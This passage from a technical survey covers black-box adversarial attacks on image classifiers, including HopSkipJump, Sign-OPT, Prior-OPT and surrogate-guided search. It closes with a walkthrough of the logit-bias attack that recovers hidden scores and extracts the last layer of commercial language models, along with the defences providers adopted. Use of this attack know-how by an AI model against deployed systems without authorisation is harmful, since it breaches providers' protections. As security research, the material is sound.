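Score-based attacks also don't have to estimate gradients. The Square attack, which Mahmood and Rathbun list among the most efficient, adds coloured squares to the picture and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. This may help explain why the best published attacks in the previous section differed by a factor of about four rather than 1.57.

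HopSkipJump doesn't work on text, because an attacker can't halve the distance between two sentences or average several random changes to a sentence. The factor of 1.57 is therefore not an estimate of how much a language model's provider gains by hiding log-probabilities.

### Optimisation from comparisons

Mathematicians have studied the closely related problem of finding the lowest point of a function when one can learn only which of two points is lower. A hard-label attack fits this description. Let $h(v)$ be the distance from the original picture to the boundary in direction $v$. To compare $v$ with a nearby direction $v'$, the attacker queries the point at distance $h(v)$ from the original picture in direction $v'$. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in direction $v'$. The Sign-OPT attack uses such comparisons to look for the direction with the smallest $h$.

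Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared searches that use function values with searches that use comparisons, when both kinds of reply are noisy. In their model, a comparison of $x$ and $y$ is correct with probability at least

$$\frac12+\min\left\{\delta_0,\ \mu|f(y)-f(x)|^{\kappa-1}\right\},$$

where $\delta_0$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. With $\kappa = 1$, comparisons are equally reliable however close the two values are. With $\kappa = 2$, they become less reliable as the values approach each other, as happens when each value carries ordinary Gaussian noise.

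For that Gaussian case, the researchers proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{d/T}$ after $T$ queries, even if it sees the noisy values themselves. Their own method, which uses only comparisons, has an error of at most about $d\sqrt{d/T}$. Both bounds fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so seeing the values doesn't improve the rate in $T$. But the second bound is $d$ times larger, and reducing an error by a factor of $d$ takes $d^2$ times as many queries. These bounds alone therefore can't show that losing magnitudes adds few queries for a picture with 150,528 values.

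A newer result closes most of that gap for noiseless replies. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, consider smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false low points. Let $A = LR^2/\varepsilon$, where $R$ is a bound on the distance from the start to the lowest point, $L$ limits how fast the slope changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the searcher will accept. With exact values, the best methods need on the order of $d\sqrt{A}$ queries when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$. The new method needs

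$$O\left(\sqrt{A}\left[d\log(2dA)+\log^2(2A)\right]\right)$$

comparisons, which is the same apart from logarithmic factors.

Comparisons cannot show how steep a function is, because doubling every value leaves every comparison unchanged. The method of Richtárik and Mahran avoids this problem by using only the gradient's direction, as HopSkipJump does. Both theoretical results suggest that one-bit replies are nearly as useful as values for this kind of search. But neither result covers a neural network's decision boundary, which need not be convex. A logarithmic factor can also be much larger than 1.57.

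The dependence on $d$ is often a bigger problem for the attacker than the lost magnitudes. According to *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020), the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to $d$ in the worst case. But if a small number $s$ of coordinates accounts for most of the gradient, the number that the paper's method needs grows with $s$ and only logarithmically with $d$.

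The image attack QEBA uses a similar shortcut, drawing its random directions from a smaller space, such as smooth patterns without fine detail. Mahmood and Rathbun describe it as needing far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. If the smaller space has $k$ dimensions and contains most of the gradient, $k$ replaces $d$ in the cosine formula. Cutting the dimensions by a factor of 100 would then reduce the queries needed for a rough estimate by nearly the same factor, a far larger reduction than knowing the magnitudes would give.

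### Distances and query counts

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and the Opt Attack. The Opt Attack is an earlier method that also searches for the direction with the nearest boundary, but it estimates distances instead of comparing them. The table gives the median change across 100 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50 classifier. Each picture's change is averaged over its pixel values and measured in brightness levels out of 255.

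| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1,000 | 24 | 22 | 6.4 |
| Any wrong label | 5,000 | 21 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Any wrong label | 20,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Chosen label | 1,000 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Chosen label | 5,000 | 54 | 47 | 25 |
| Chosen label | 20,000 | 27 | 35 | 7.2 |

In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. It also takes less time, because the attacker can send a batch of test moves at once, while each move of the Boundary Attack depends on the previous reply.

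Targeted attacks on large images still required many queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to produce adversarial images about as close to the originals as those from the Carlini & Wagner attack, which uses gradients. On ImageNet, its images were still farther from the originals than Carlini & Wagner's after 25,000 queries.

A second version of HopSkipJump limits the largest change to any one pixel. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, the median for this largest change was 9.1% of the brightness range. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues kept the change within 5% on a different classifier, but needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

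Some later attacks still estimate the boundary's direction, while others avoid doing so, a distinction drawn in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes GeoDA and qFool as using estimates similar to HopSkipJump's to approximate the boundary by a flat surface. It says these estimates take so many queries that other researchers turned to exploiting the boundary's geometry instead. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives expected cosines for estimators of the Sign-OPT type and improves these estimators with gradients from surrogate models, which the next section covers.

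HopSkipJump is still used to test robustness. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs it for eight rounds against cybersecurity classifiers, with 20 random directions per gradient estimate.

### Tests on defended models

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defended classifiers of handwritten digits. Against the distilled network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of pictures with only 1,000 queries, under the same 30% limit per pixel as in the previous section. Against the adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11%, slightly more than the 7.4% for BIM, a standard attack that uses the model's gradients. The low rate is therefore due more to the strength of the defence than to the attacker's lack of scores.

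The researchers then attacked a model that has no gradient. It turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. With the cut-off at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median change of 27 brightness levels after 3,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's median was still about 46 levels after 25,000 queries.

Another defence, region-based classification, labels many random points around a picture and returns the most common label. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of pictures under the 30% limit. But the random voting made labels near the boundary inconsistent, so the researchers had to make the boundary search coarser to keep the attack stable.

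The HopSkipJump paper suggests two defences aimed at this method. A provider could limit queries near the decision boundary, or add an "unknown" label for pictures the classifier is unsure about, which would widen the boundary into a band.

### When the answers are random

If a classifier sometimes answers at random, the boundary search is the first part of HopSkipJump to fail. One false reply can make the search permanently discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. All the test moves may then start too far from the boundary to be useful.

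The gradient estimate is much sturdier. If each reply has a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping, the forward part of the estimate shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ and the sideways noise stays the same. When $B$ is much smaller than $d$, the attacker can restore the cosine by multiplying the number of queries by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

A 5% flip rate therefore increases the number of queries by 23%, a 10% rate increases it by 56%, and a 40% rate multiplies it by 25. In the error bound that Cai and colleagues use, the number of queries also grows as $(p-1/2)^{-2}$, where $p$ is the probability that a reply is correct.

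PopSkipJump replaces the fragile search with one that allows for errors. It keeps a running estimate of where the boundary is, how gradually the answers change across it and how often they are wrong. It chooses each query point to improve this estimate as much as it can. The attack then uses the cosine formula to work out how many test moves it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have without noise.

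Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 handwritten digits, randomly replacing a share of the classifier's answers with another label. The table gives the median distance from the original to the boundary point each attack found, relative to HopSkipJump without noise, with the median number of queries in brackets. For the middle column, they repeated every query three times and took the majority answer.

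| Answers changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (12,844) | 1.0 (38,532) | 1.0 (14,270) |
| 5% | 3.5 (13,333) | 1.2 (42,009) | 1.0 (17,856) |
| 10% | 6.0 (13,108) | 2.2 (40,813) | 1.1 (17,931) |

Changing one answer in 20 ruined HopSkipJump's results, and the Boundary Attack did even worse, ending 34 times further from the original input than it had without noise. PopSkipJump did almost as well as before, using about a quarter more queries. At the 10% rate, that increase is smaller than the 56% given by the formula, probably because a wrong label changed at random usually became another wrong label, which did not mislead the attack.

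The researchers also tested defences that add randomness by switching off parts of the network, adding noise to the picture, or cropping and resizing it. PopSkipJump got about as close to the original picture against these defences as HopSkipJump did on the same classifier without them. The researchers conclude that the defences offer almost no extra robustness. This conclusion is about the size of the final change, not the number of queries, which could reach a million at high noise levels. Heavy randomness can therefore still be a real obstacle when a provider limits queries, although honest users may also get less reliable answers.

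Some kinds of randomness can reveal information to an attacker. One of the tested classifiers draws its label according to its probabilities instead of always returning the most likely one, much as a language model draws its tokens. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that anyone who repeats the same query often enough can recover those probabilities to any precision. If a label has a probability of about one half, 2,500 repetitions measure it with a typical error of one percentage point. An attacker can therefore still estimate the scores of a provider that hides them but samples its answers, though this takes many queries.

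## Hard-label attacks on image classifiers with a surrogate's help

An attacker with a surrogate can add the surrogate's gradient to the random directions that HopSkipJump tests. Two classifiers rarely have the same decision boundary, so this gradient is only a guess at the target's gradient. But it can be a much better guess than a random direction, and the attacker can check it using only the target's labels.

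### Earlier ways of using a surrogate

The Biased Boundary Attack (2019) tilts the Boundary Attack's random moves towards the surrogate's gradient, using a fixed weight chosen by experiment. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* compares this attack with Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, on an ImageNet classifier, Swin Transformer. After 2,000 queries, the biased attack's pictures differed from the originals by about 19 brightness levels per pixel value, compared with 35 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT was ahead, at 6.5 levels against 9.3. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the surrogate helping far from the boundary and hindering the attack close to it.

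*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) searches for the best weighting of 20 surrogates. The method computes a picture that fools the weighted group, then raises or lowers one weight at a time depending on how the target's scores respond. The search therefore adjusts only 20 numbers instead of the picture's 150,528 pixel values. When the target returned scores, targeted attacks on three classifiers needed two or three queries on average and succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of pictures, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel.

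A target that returns only labels gives no scores for adjusting the weights. The researchers therefore tuned the weights against a stand-in, VGG-19, saved the picture from every step, and sent these pictures to the real target one by one until one worked. On 100 images, this fooled five of six targets almost every time. Hiding the scores gave those five models very little protection, because the attacker could get useful scores from another model. Each picture made with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds to compute on one graphics card.

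Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, studied attackers limited to 1,000 queries. Their attack, SQBA, follows the surrogate's gradients until its steps become very short, then switches to random directions like HopSkipJump's. An attack counted as successful if the change to the image, measured as a vector, was at most 10% as long as the original image. The table compares SQBA's success rates on two ImageNet classifiers, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate, with the highest rate among HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, the Boundary Attack and its biased version.

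| Target | Queries | Best other attack | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100 | 11.4% | 65.5% |
| VGG-16 | 250 | 13.6% | 69.2% |
| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 100 | 5.5% | 33.8% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 250 | 7.5% | 38.2% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 1,000 | 24.6% | 55.2% |

SQBA's success rate was five to six times as high at 100 and 250 queries, but only about twice as high at 1,000. Most of its successes came within the first 100 queries, when the other attacks had yielded little information about the boundary.

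### Ray search with a surrogate

SQBA either follows the surrogate or ignores it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* presents Prior-OPT, an attack that measures in every round how useful the surrogate's gradient is and weights it accordingly.

Prior-OPT is a form of ray search. Like Sign-OPT, it looks for the direction $v$ with the smallest $h(v)$, the distance from the original picture to the boundary along a straight line in that direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, $h(v)$ is 83 units in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 50 in the direction (1, 0).

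Measuring $h(v)$ takes a binary search of perhaps 20 queries. Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by using one query per random direction to compare distances. Like HopSkipJump, it estimates the gradient by adding up the directions, each weighted by the sign of its result. It then turns $v$ opposite to the estimated gradient of $h$.

The surrogate has its own distance to its own boundary, $\hat h(v)$. A binary search has no derivative, so the attacker can't differentiate $\hat h$ directly. Let $\hat S(v,\lambda)$ be the surrogate's value of $S$ at distance $\lambda$ along the ray. At the surrogate's boundary, $\hat S$ is zero and

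$$\nabla \hat h(v) = -\frac{\nabla_v \hat S(v,\lambda)}{\partial \hat S/\partial \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \hat h(v).$$

If turning the ray slightly raises $\hat S$ at that point, the point is now past the boundary, so the boundary has moved closer. The denominator is a scalar, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies on. The attacker therefore needs only a binary search on the surrogate and one backward pass, neither of which uses a query to the target. The formula holds if $\hat S$ is smooth and its derivative along the ray is nonzero at the boundary.

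Each round of Prior-OPT has four stages.

1. **Collect directions.** The attack computes a gradient from each of $s$ surrogates and draws $q-s$ random directions. In the tests, $q$ was 200.
2. **Remove the overlap.** It takes the directions in order, surrogates first, and subtracts from each one whatever it shares with those before it. All the directions are then at right angles to each other.
3. **Combine the random directions.** It spends one query on each random direction and adds them up by sign, as Sign-OPT does. The result is a single direction $w$, scaled to length 1.
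4. **Measure the slopes.** It uses binary searches to find how much $h$ changes along each surrogate direction $p_i$ and along $w$. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{h(v+\sigma p_i)-h(v)}{\sigma}\,p_i+\frac{h(v+\sigma w)-h(v)}{\sigma}\,w,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the test move. The attack then turns $v$ against $\hat g$, searching for the best step length.

The binary searches are worth the extra queries because surrogates vary in quality. Random directions are all about equally bad, so weighting them equally loses little. A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, also gives each surrogate just one query and the same weight as a random direction. With 200 equally weighted directions, even a perfect surrogate would produce an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07.

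Measuring the slope also corrects for a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way. If $h$ rises where the surrogate predicts a fall, the slope changes sign and the attack moves in the opposite direction. An exactly reversed gradient is therefore as useful as a correct one, and a surrogate is useless only if its gradient is at right angles to the target's.

### What the cosine analysis proves

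Let $\alpha_i$ be the cosine between the surrogate direction $p_i$ and the true gradient of $h$, and let $A$ be the sum of the squares $\alpha_i^2$. If $\gamma$ is the cosine between Prior-OPT's estimate and the true gradient, the paper proves that

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = A+(1-A)\,\frac{1+\frac{2}{\pi}(q-s-1)}{d-s}.$$

The first term comes from the surrogates and the second from the random directions. Each random direction adds about $2/(\pi d)$, consistent with the cosine formula for HopSkipJump. A surrogate improves the estimate if its squared cosine exceeds that amount. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the cosine must be above 0.0021.

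That threshold doesn't count the queries used by the binary searches, of which there are two per round with one surrogate. If each search takes 20 queries, the attacker could have tested 40 more random directions instead, so the surrogate needs a cosine of about 0.013 to be equally useful.

The proof assumes that $h$ is differentiable and that the test moves are small enough that curvature doesn't matter. It covers only the accuracy of one gradient estimate, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole attack will find the nearest boundary.

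### A worked example

The formula converts surrogate quality into an equivalent number of queries. The following estimate is idealised because it assumes a flat boundary, perfectly measured slopes and a surrogate with a cosine of exactly 0.2.

For a 224 by 224 colour picture, with $d = 150{,}528$, the previous section put the cosine after 100 label-only queries at 0.021. To reach 0.2 with labels alone, the attacker needs $B$ queries, where

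$$\frac{2B}{\pi d}=0.2^2, \qquad B=\frac{\pi\times150{,}528\times0.04}{2}\approx9{,}460.$$

This version of the formula assumes that $B$ is much smaller than $d$. The fuller version from the previous section gives about 9,850 queries. In both cases, the surrogate's gradient is as useful as roughly 10,000 queries.

Adding the 100 random directions to the surrogate raises Prior-OPT's cosine only from 0.200 to 0.201. Prior-Sign-OPT, which counts the surrogate as one vote in 101, gets only 0.040.

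The value of a surrogate grows with the square of its cosine and in proportion to the number of pixel values, as the next table shows.

| Surrogate's cosine | Worth in label queries, 224 by 224 picture | Worth in label queries, CIFAR-10 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 590 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 9,500 | 190 |

On small images, random directions are already fairly informative, so a surrogate saves fewer queries. This may be why Prior-OPT, the best attack in most ImageNet tests, lost to SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10.

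Using several surrogates helps most when their gradients differ. If two surrogates' gradients each have a cosine of 0.2 with the target's gradient, combining them raises the cosine to 0.28 when they are at right angles to each other, to 0.23 when the cosine between them is 0.5, and not at all when they are identical.

By the same arithmetic, an estimate that takes 100 queries with scores takes 157 without them. A surrogate with a cosine of just 0.016 makes up for the difference, not counting the queries needed to decide how much weight to give it. Scores remain an advantage because an attacker who has them can use a surrogate too, but with a surrogate the label-only attack needs far fewer queries.

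### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

The researchers compared Prior-OPT with 11 other hard-label attacks on eight ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 pictures for each classifier. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. An attack succeeded if the root-mean-square change in pixel values was below about 8 brightness levels.

Prior-OPT did best when the surrogate was closely related to the target. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and the deeper ResNet-101 as target, it succeeded on 87% of images after 2,000 queries and on all of them after 10,000, compared with 96% for Sign-OPT after 10,000. Prior-OPT's average change to the images was already smaller after 3,000 queries than Sign-OPT's after 10,000.

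This is a little over a threefold reduction in queries, far less than the hundredfold reduction for a single estimate in the worked example. The surrogate's cosine may have been well below 0.2, and a full attack also spends queries on finding a starting direction, choosing step lengths and measuring distances. The worked example therefore shows how the value of a surrogate scales, but not how many queries a full attack needs.

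In untargeted attacks, a surrogate can also supply the starting direction. The researchers ran an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate and started the ray search in the direction of the resulting image. On ResNet-101, this raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 42% to 95%. After 10,000 queries, the success rates with and without this starting direction were almost equal.

The hardest target was CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions instead of ImageNet labels. The surrogates were all ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the test used only images that CLIP and every surrogate classified correctly.

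| Surrogates | Success after 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 31.3% | 73.4% |
| Five models | 39.2% | 89.8% |

With five surrogates, the attack succeeded twice as often after 1,000 queries as Sign-OPT did after 10,000. None of the surrogates was a copy of CLIP or had similar training, so an attacker doesn't need a stolen model to benefit. Extra surrogates eventually stop helping. On ResNet-101, the fifth added nothing to the first four.

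### Faster search with PARS-OPT

The follow-up paper, from December 2025, keeps Prior-OPT's way of estimating gradients but changes how the search uses them. Its attack, PARS-OPT, uses momentum. It stores a second direction that accumulates earlier steps, and estimates the next gradient at a point between this direction and the current one. ARS-OPT is the same attack without a surrogate.

The researchers prove that, for an idealised version of the attack and a smooth, convex $h$, the error after $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^2$. Their corresponding guarantee for Sign-OPT is $(\ln T)/T$. A real classifier's $h$ may not be convex, so the experiments are better evidence of the gain.

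The next table gives the average change on Swin Transformer, in brightness levels per pixel value. The attacks with surrogates used ResNet-50 and ConViT. Versions marked "S" draw their random directions from a smaller space of 9,408 dimensions.

| Attack | Surrogates | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 3.2 | 12.0 |
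| ARS-OPT | none | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| PARS-OPT-S | two | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Momentum and surrogates both helped in untargeted attacks, where PARS-OPT had the best result. Against CLIP, it had a success rate of 78.8% after 10,000 queries, compared with 73.4% for Prior-OPT using the same two surrogates. In targeted attacks, almost all of the improvement came from momentum and the smaller space, and the best attack used no surrogate.

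The exchange rate may explain this. As with QEBA, the smaller space can make each label query more valuable, here by up to 16 times, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 may be equivalent to only about 590 queries instead of 9,500. The binary searches needed to weigh a weak surrogate may even use more queries than it saves.

### Where surrogates fail

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, while vision transformers divide the picture into patches and compare them with each other. The table gives Prior-OPT's success rates against three vision transformers after 10,000 queries, with ResNet-50, the transformer-based ConViT, or both as the surrogate.

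| Target | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConViT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.3% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| GC ViT | 85.9% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 74.7% | 73.0% | 91.8% | 94.5% |

Against ViT and Swin Transformer, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate was slightly worse than using none, while a ConViT surrogate helped on all three targets. The one hard target for the ensemble method of Cai and colleagues was also a vision transformer. Their first picture fooled it 18% of the time, and trying the other saved pictures raised this to 63%. Only one of their 20 surrogates was a vision transformer. A provider with an unusual architecture may therefore be better protected, but only until attackers have a similar public model.

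In a targeted attack, the surrogate may not assign the chosen label to any point along the ray. The distance to that label is then infinite and has no gradient. Prior-OPT instead uses another wrong label that the surrogate does assign along the ray, so the gradient describes the distance to a different class. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 targeted queries but behind it after 20,000. Prior-Sign-OPT stayed ahead, probably because it doesn't use binary searches on a poor gradient.

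**Robustly trained targets.** Adversarial training removed most of SQBA's advantage over HopSkipJump. Against an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with GoogLeNet as surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 79.2% of pictures after 1,000 queries, compared with 60.5% for HopSkipJump. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% and HopSkipJump on 22.1%. The training also made the classifier much less accurate for honest users, with accuracy on unaltered pictures falling from 93% to 67%.

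Attackers can respond to adversarial training by training their surrogates the same way. In the ImageNet tests on defended models, Prior-OPT did best with two adversarially trained surrogates. These had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the targets, which favours the attacker.

### When the surrogate misleads

To test an attack that relies entirely on surrogates, the Prior-OPT researchers removed the random directions. They then counted how many targeted attacks on GC ViT had succeeded after different numbers of queries.

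| Directions tested | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only (Sign-OPT) | 1.9% | 8.5% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-50 only | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT only | 12.5% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 plus random | 4.6% | 14.2% | 60.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT plus random | 9.2% | 24.7% | 60.7% |

With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the attack stopped improving by 2,000 of its 20,000 queries. A single surrogate gives the attack only one line to move along in each round. Once neither direction along that line brings the boundary closer, the image stops changing, so the surrogate keeps producing the same gradient.

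Random directions let a stalled attack progress again because they don't depend on the surrogate. When $A$ is zero, the second term of the cosine formula remains, so even a useless surrogate can't reduce the expected accuracy below what the random directions provide. The only wasted queries are those used to measure the surrogate's slope. At 5,000 queries, the two surrogates had nearly tripled the success rate, but by 20,000, Prior-OPT and Sign-OPT had almost the same rate. In this test, the surrogates therefore helped mainly when the attacker had few queries available.

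## How OpenAI and Google restricted log-probabilities, 2023 to 2026

By 2024, OpenAI and Google had both changed what developers could learn from their language models, after researchers used the models' scores to steal part of one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini and colleagues, describes the attack. Its method for recovering hidden scores would help any attacker who wants them, though the researchers weren't trying to jailbreak a model. The method can work even when the interface returns only the chosen token.

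### How logit bias reveals hidden scores

If a token would not normally rank first, the attacker uses logit bias to raise its logit until it does. The smallest bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one.

Suppose a language model has only three tokens, "wolf", "dog" and "fox", with the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0 from the earlier example. The model always writes the token with the highest logit, and the interface returns only that token. Without any bias, the reply is "wolf". The attacker looks for the smallest bias that changes the reply to "dog", assuming that this bias lies between 0 and 4.

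| Bias on "dog" | Biased logit of "dog" | Reply | Smallest winning bias is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.10 | dog | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 2.10 | dog | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | wolf | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.85 | dog | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1.72 | wolf | 0.625 and 0.75 |

The middle of the last range is 0.69, so "dog" is about 0.69 behind "wolf". Five more queries put "fox" about 1.81 behind. The attacker doesn't know the actual logits but needs only the gaps between them, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit shifts by the same amount. With "wolf" set to 0, the logits 0, −0.69 and −1.81 give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The attacker has used eleven queries to recover all three hidden probabilities to two decimal places.

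Log-probabilities make this much faster. Suppose the interface returns them for the top two tokens, and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to "fox". The reply now contains "fox" and "wolf". Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit when it computes log-probabilities, so that amount cancels when the attacker takes the difference between two of them. If $R$ is a reference token such as "wolf", $y$ stands for the returned log-probabilities and $B$ is the bias on token $i$, the gap between the original logits is

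$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

Here the log-probabilities differ by −8.21, and adding 10 gives the correct gap of 1.79 after a single query. With the top five tokens visible, one query can compare four tokens with the reference, so each score takes 0.25 queries.

Even one log-probability is enough. If the attacker gives "dog" a bias of −1, "dog" takes a smaller share of the total, and the log-probability of "wolf" rises from −0.51 to −0.30. The size of that rise reveals the probability of "dog":

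$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1-e^{-0.51+0.30}}{1-e^{-1}} \approx 0.30.$$

### The cost per recovered score

Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method took per token and how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones, in bits of precision, where each extra bit halves the error.

| Reply contains | Method | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 log-probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
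| Top 1 log-probability | Lower one token by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Best search over several tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best search without log-probabilities gets almost 5 bits from each reply, while the one-token search gets less than one. When the attacker raises the scores of several tokens at once, the reply shows which of them scored highest. A hard label from a list of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits, far more than a refusal.

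Losing log-probabilities raised the number of queries per score from 0.25 to 3.7, a factor of about 15. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that having both logit bias and log-probabilities makes the attack 10 times more efficient, but they don't show how they reached that number, and it may be a round figure. They also calculate that their best search without log-probabilities is within a factor of two of the optimum. A better search could therefore reduce the ratio to about 7, if the attack with log-probabilities stayed the same.

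These ratios measure the effort needed to recover scores, not to jailbreak a model. They show that an interface that returns no scores can still let a user work them out with enough queries.

### What the recovered scores gave away

A language model's last layer turns the hidden state, a fairly short list of numbers, into one logit for every token. In the smallest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32,000 tokens. The logits therefore can't vary independently. If the three-token model had a hidden state of one number, every set of logits it produced would be a multiple of the same three numbers.

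An attacker who can recover the full list of logits for a prompt can measure the model's width, which is the length of its hidden state. The attacker collects these lists for different prompts until every new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of linearly independent lists is the width. The same lists also reveal the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation.

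The researchers found the widths of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models, 1,024 and 2,048, for about $1 and $2 in queries. Extracting the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting their last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They had OpenAI's permission for these tests and, at its request, did not publish the GPT-3.5 widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta developed a very similar method at the same time, and in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) they estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

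One layer is a small part of a model and can't run on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. The attack mattered mainly because it was the first to extract precise information about the internals of a commercial language model through its public interface.

### The changes of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped developers from requesting log-probabilities together with "echo", an option that repeated the user's prompt in the reply, though it kept each option available separately. Together, the two options returned log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens, so a single long query could reveal them at many positions.

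Carlini and colleagues reported their attack to the affected companies before publishing it. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers say only that these changes resemble the defences they propose, which include the following.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Developers lose a way to control the model's wording |
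| Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Stops it | Developers can forbid words but not favour them |
| Refuse queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities | Makes it about 10 times dearer | Developers can't combine the two features |
| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model becomes less useful |
| Limit logit-bias queries for each prompt | Prevents recovery of enough scores | The provider must track queries across all accounts |
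| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Hides the true width | The provider must alter the model itself |

The researchers tried the false dimensions on GPT-2 Small, an old open model, and made its width look like 1,024 instead of 768.

Estimates from Finlayson and colleagues help explain why removing logit bias protects a model better than removing log-probabilities. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, recovering one full list of probabilities would take about 20,000 queries with the top five log-probabilities and 800,000 without any. Removing log-probabilities would raise the price of mapping the model's whole range of outputs from $410 to $16,384, which a competing company could easily pay.

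The 800,000 figure corresponds to a base-10 logarithm in the formula for the search, but the logarithm should be base 2 because each query in a binary search halves the range. Using base 2 gives about 2.7 million queries. The faster search by Carlini and colleagues would need only about 370,000. The attack remains possible without log-probabilities at any of these counts.

Without logit bias, an attacker can't recover scores for all 100,000 tokens using the attacks in the paper by Carlini and colleagues, all of which require it. The interface would keep showing the same five most likely tokens for a given prompt, and the attacker would have no way to see the other 99,995. The paper warns, though, that other settings might also leak scores over many queries, including temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

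### What a shorter list of scores costs the attacker

A provider can also return log-probabilities for fewer tokens. In the stable version of the method by Finlayson and colleagues, each query yields $k-1$ new scores when the reply contains the top $k$. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting all the scores takes about 5,300 queries with the top 20, 25,000 with the top five and 100,000 with the top two. Cutting the list from 20 to five therefore increases the number of queries less than fivefold.

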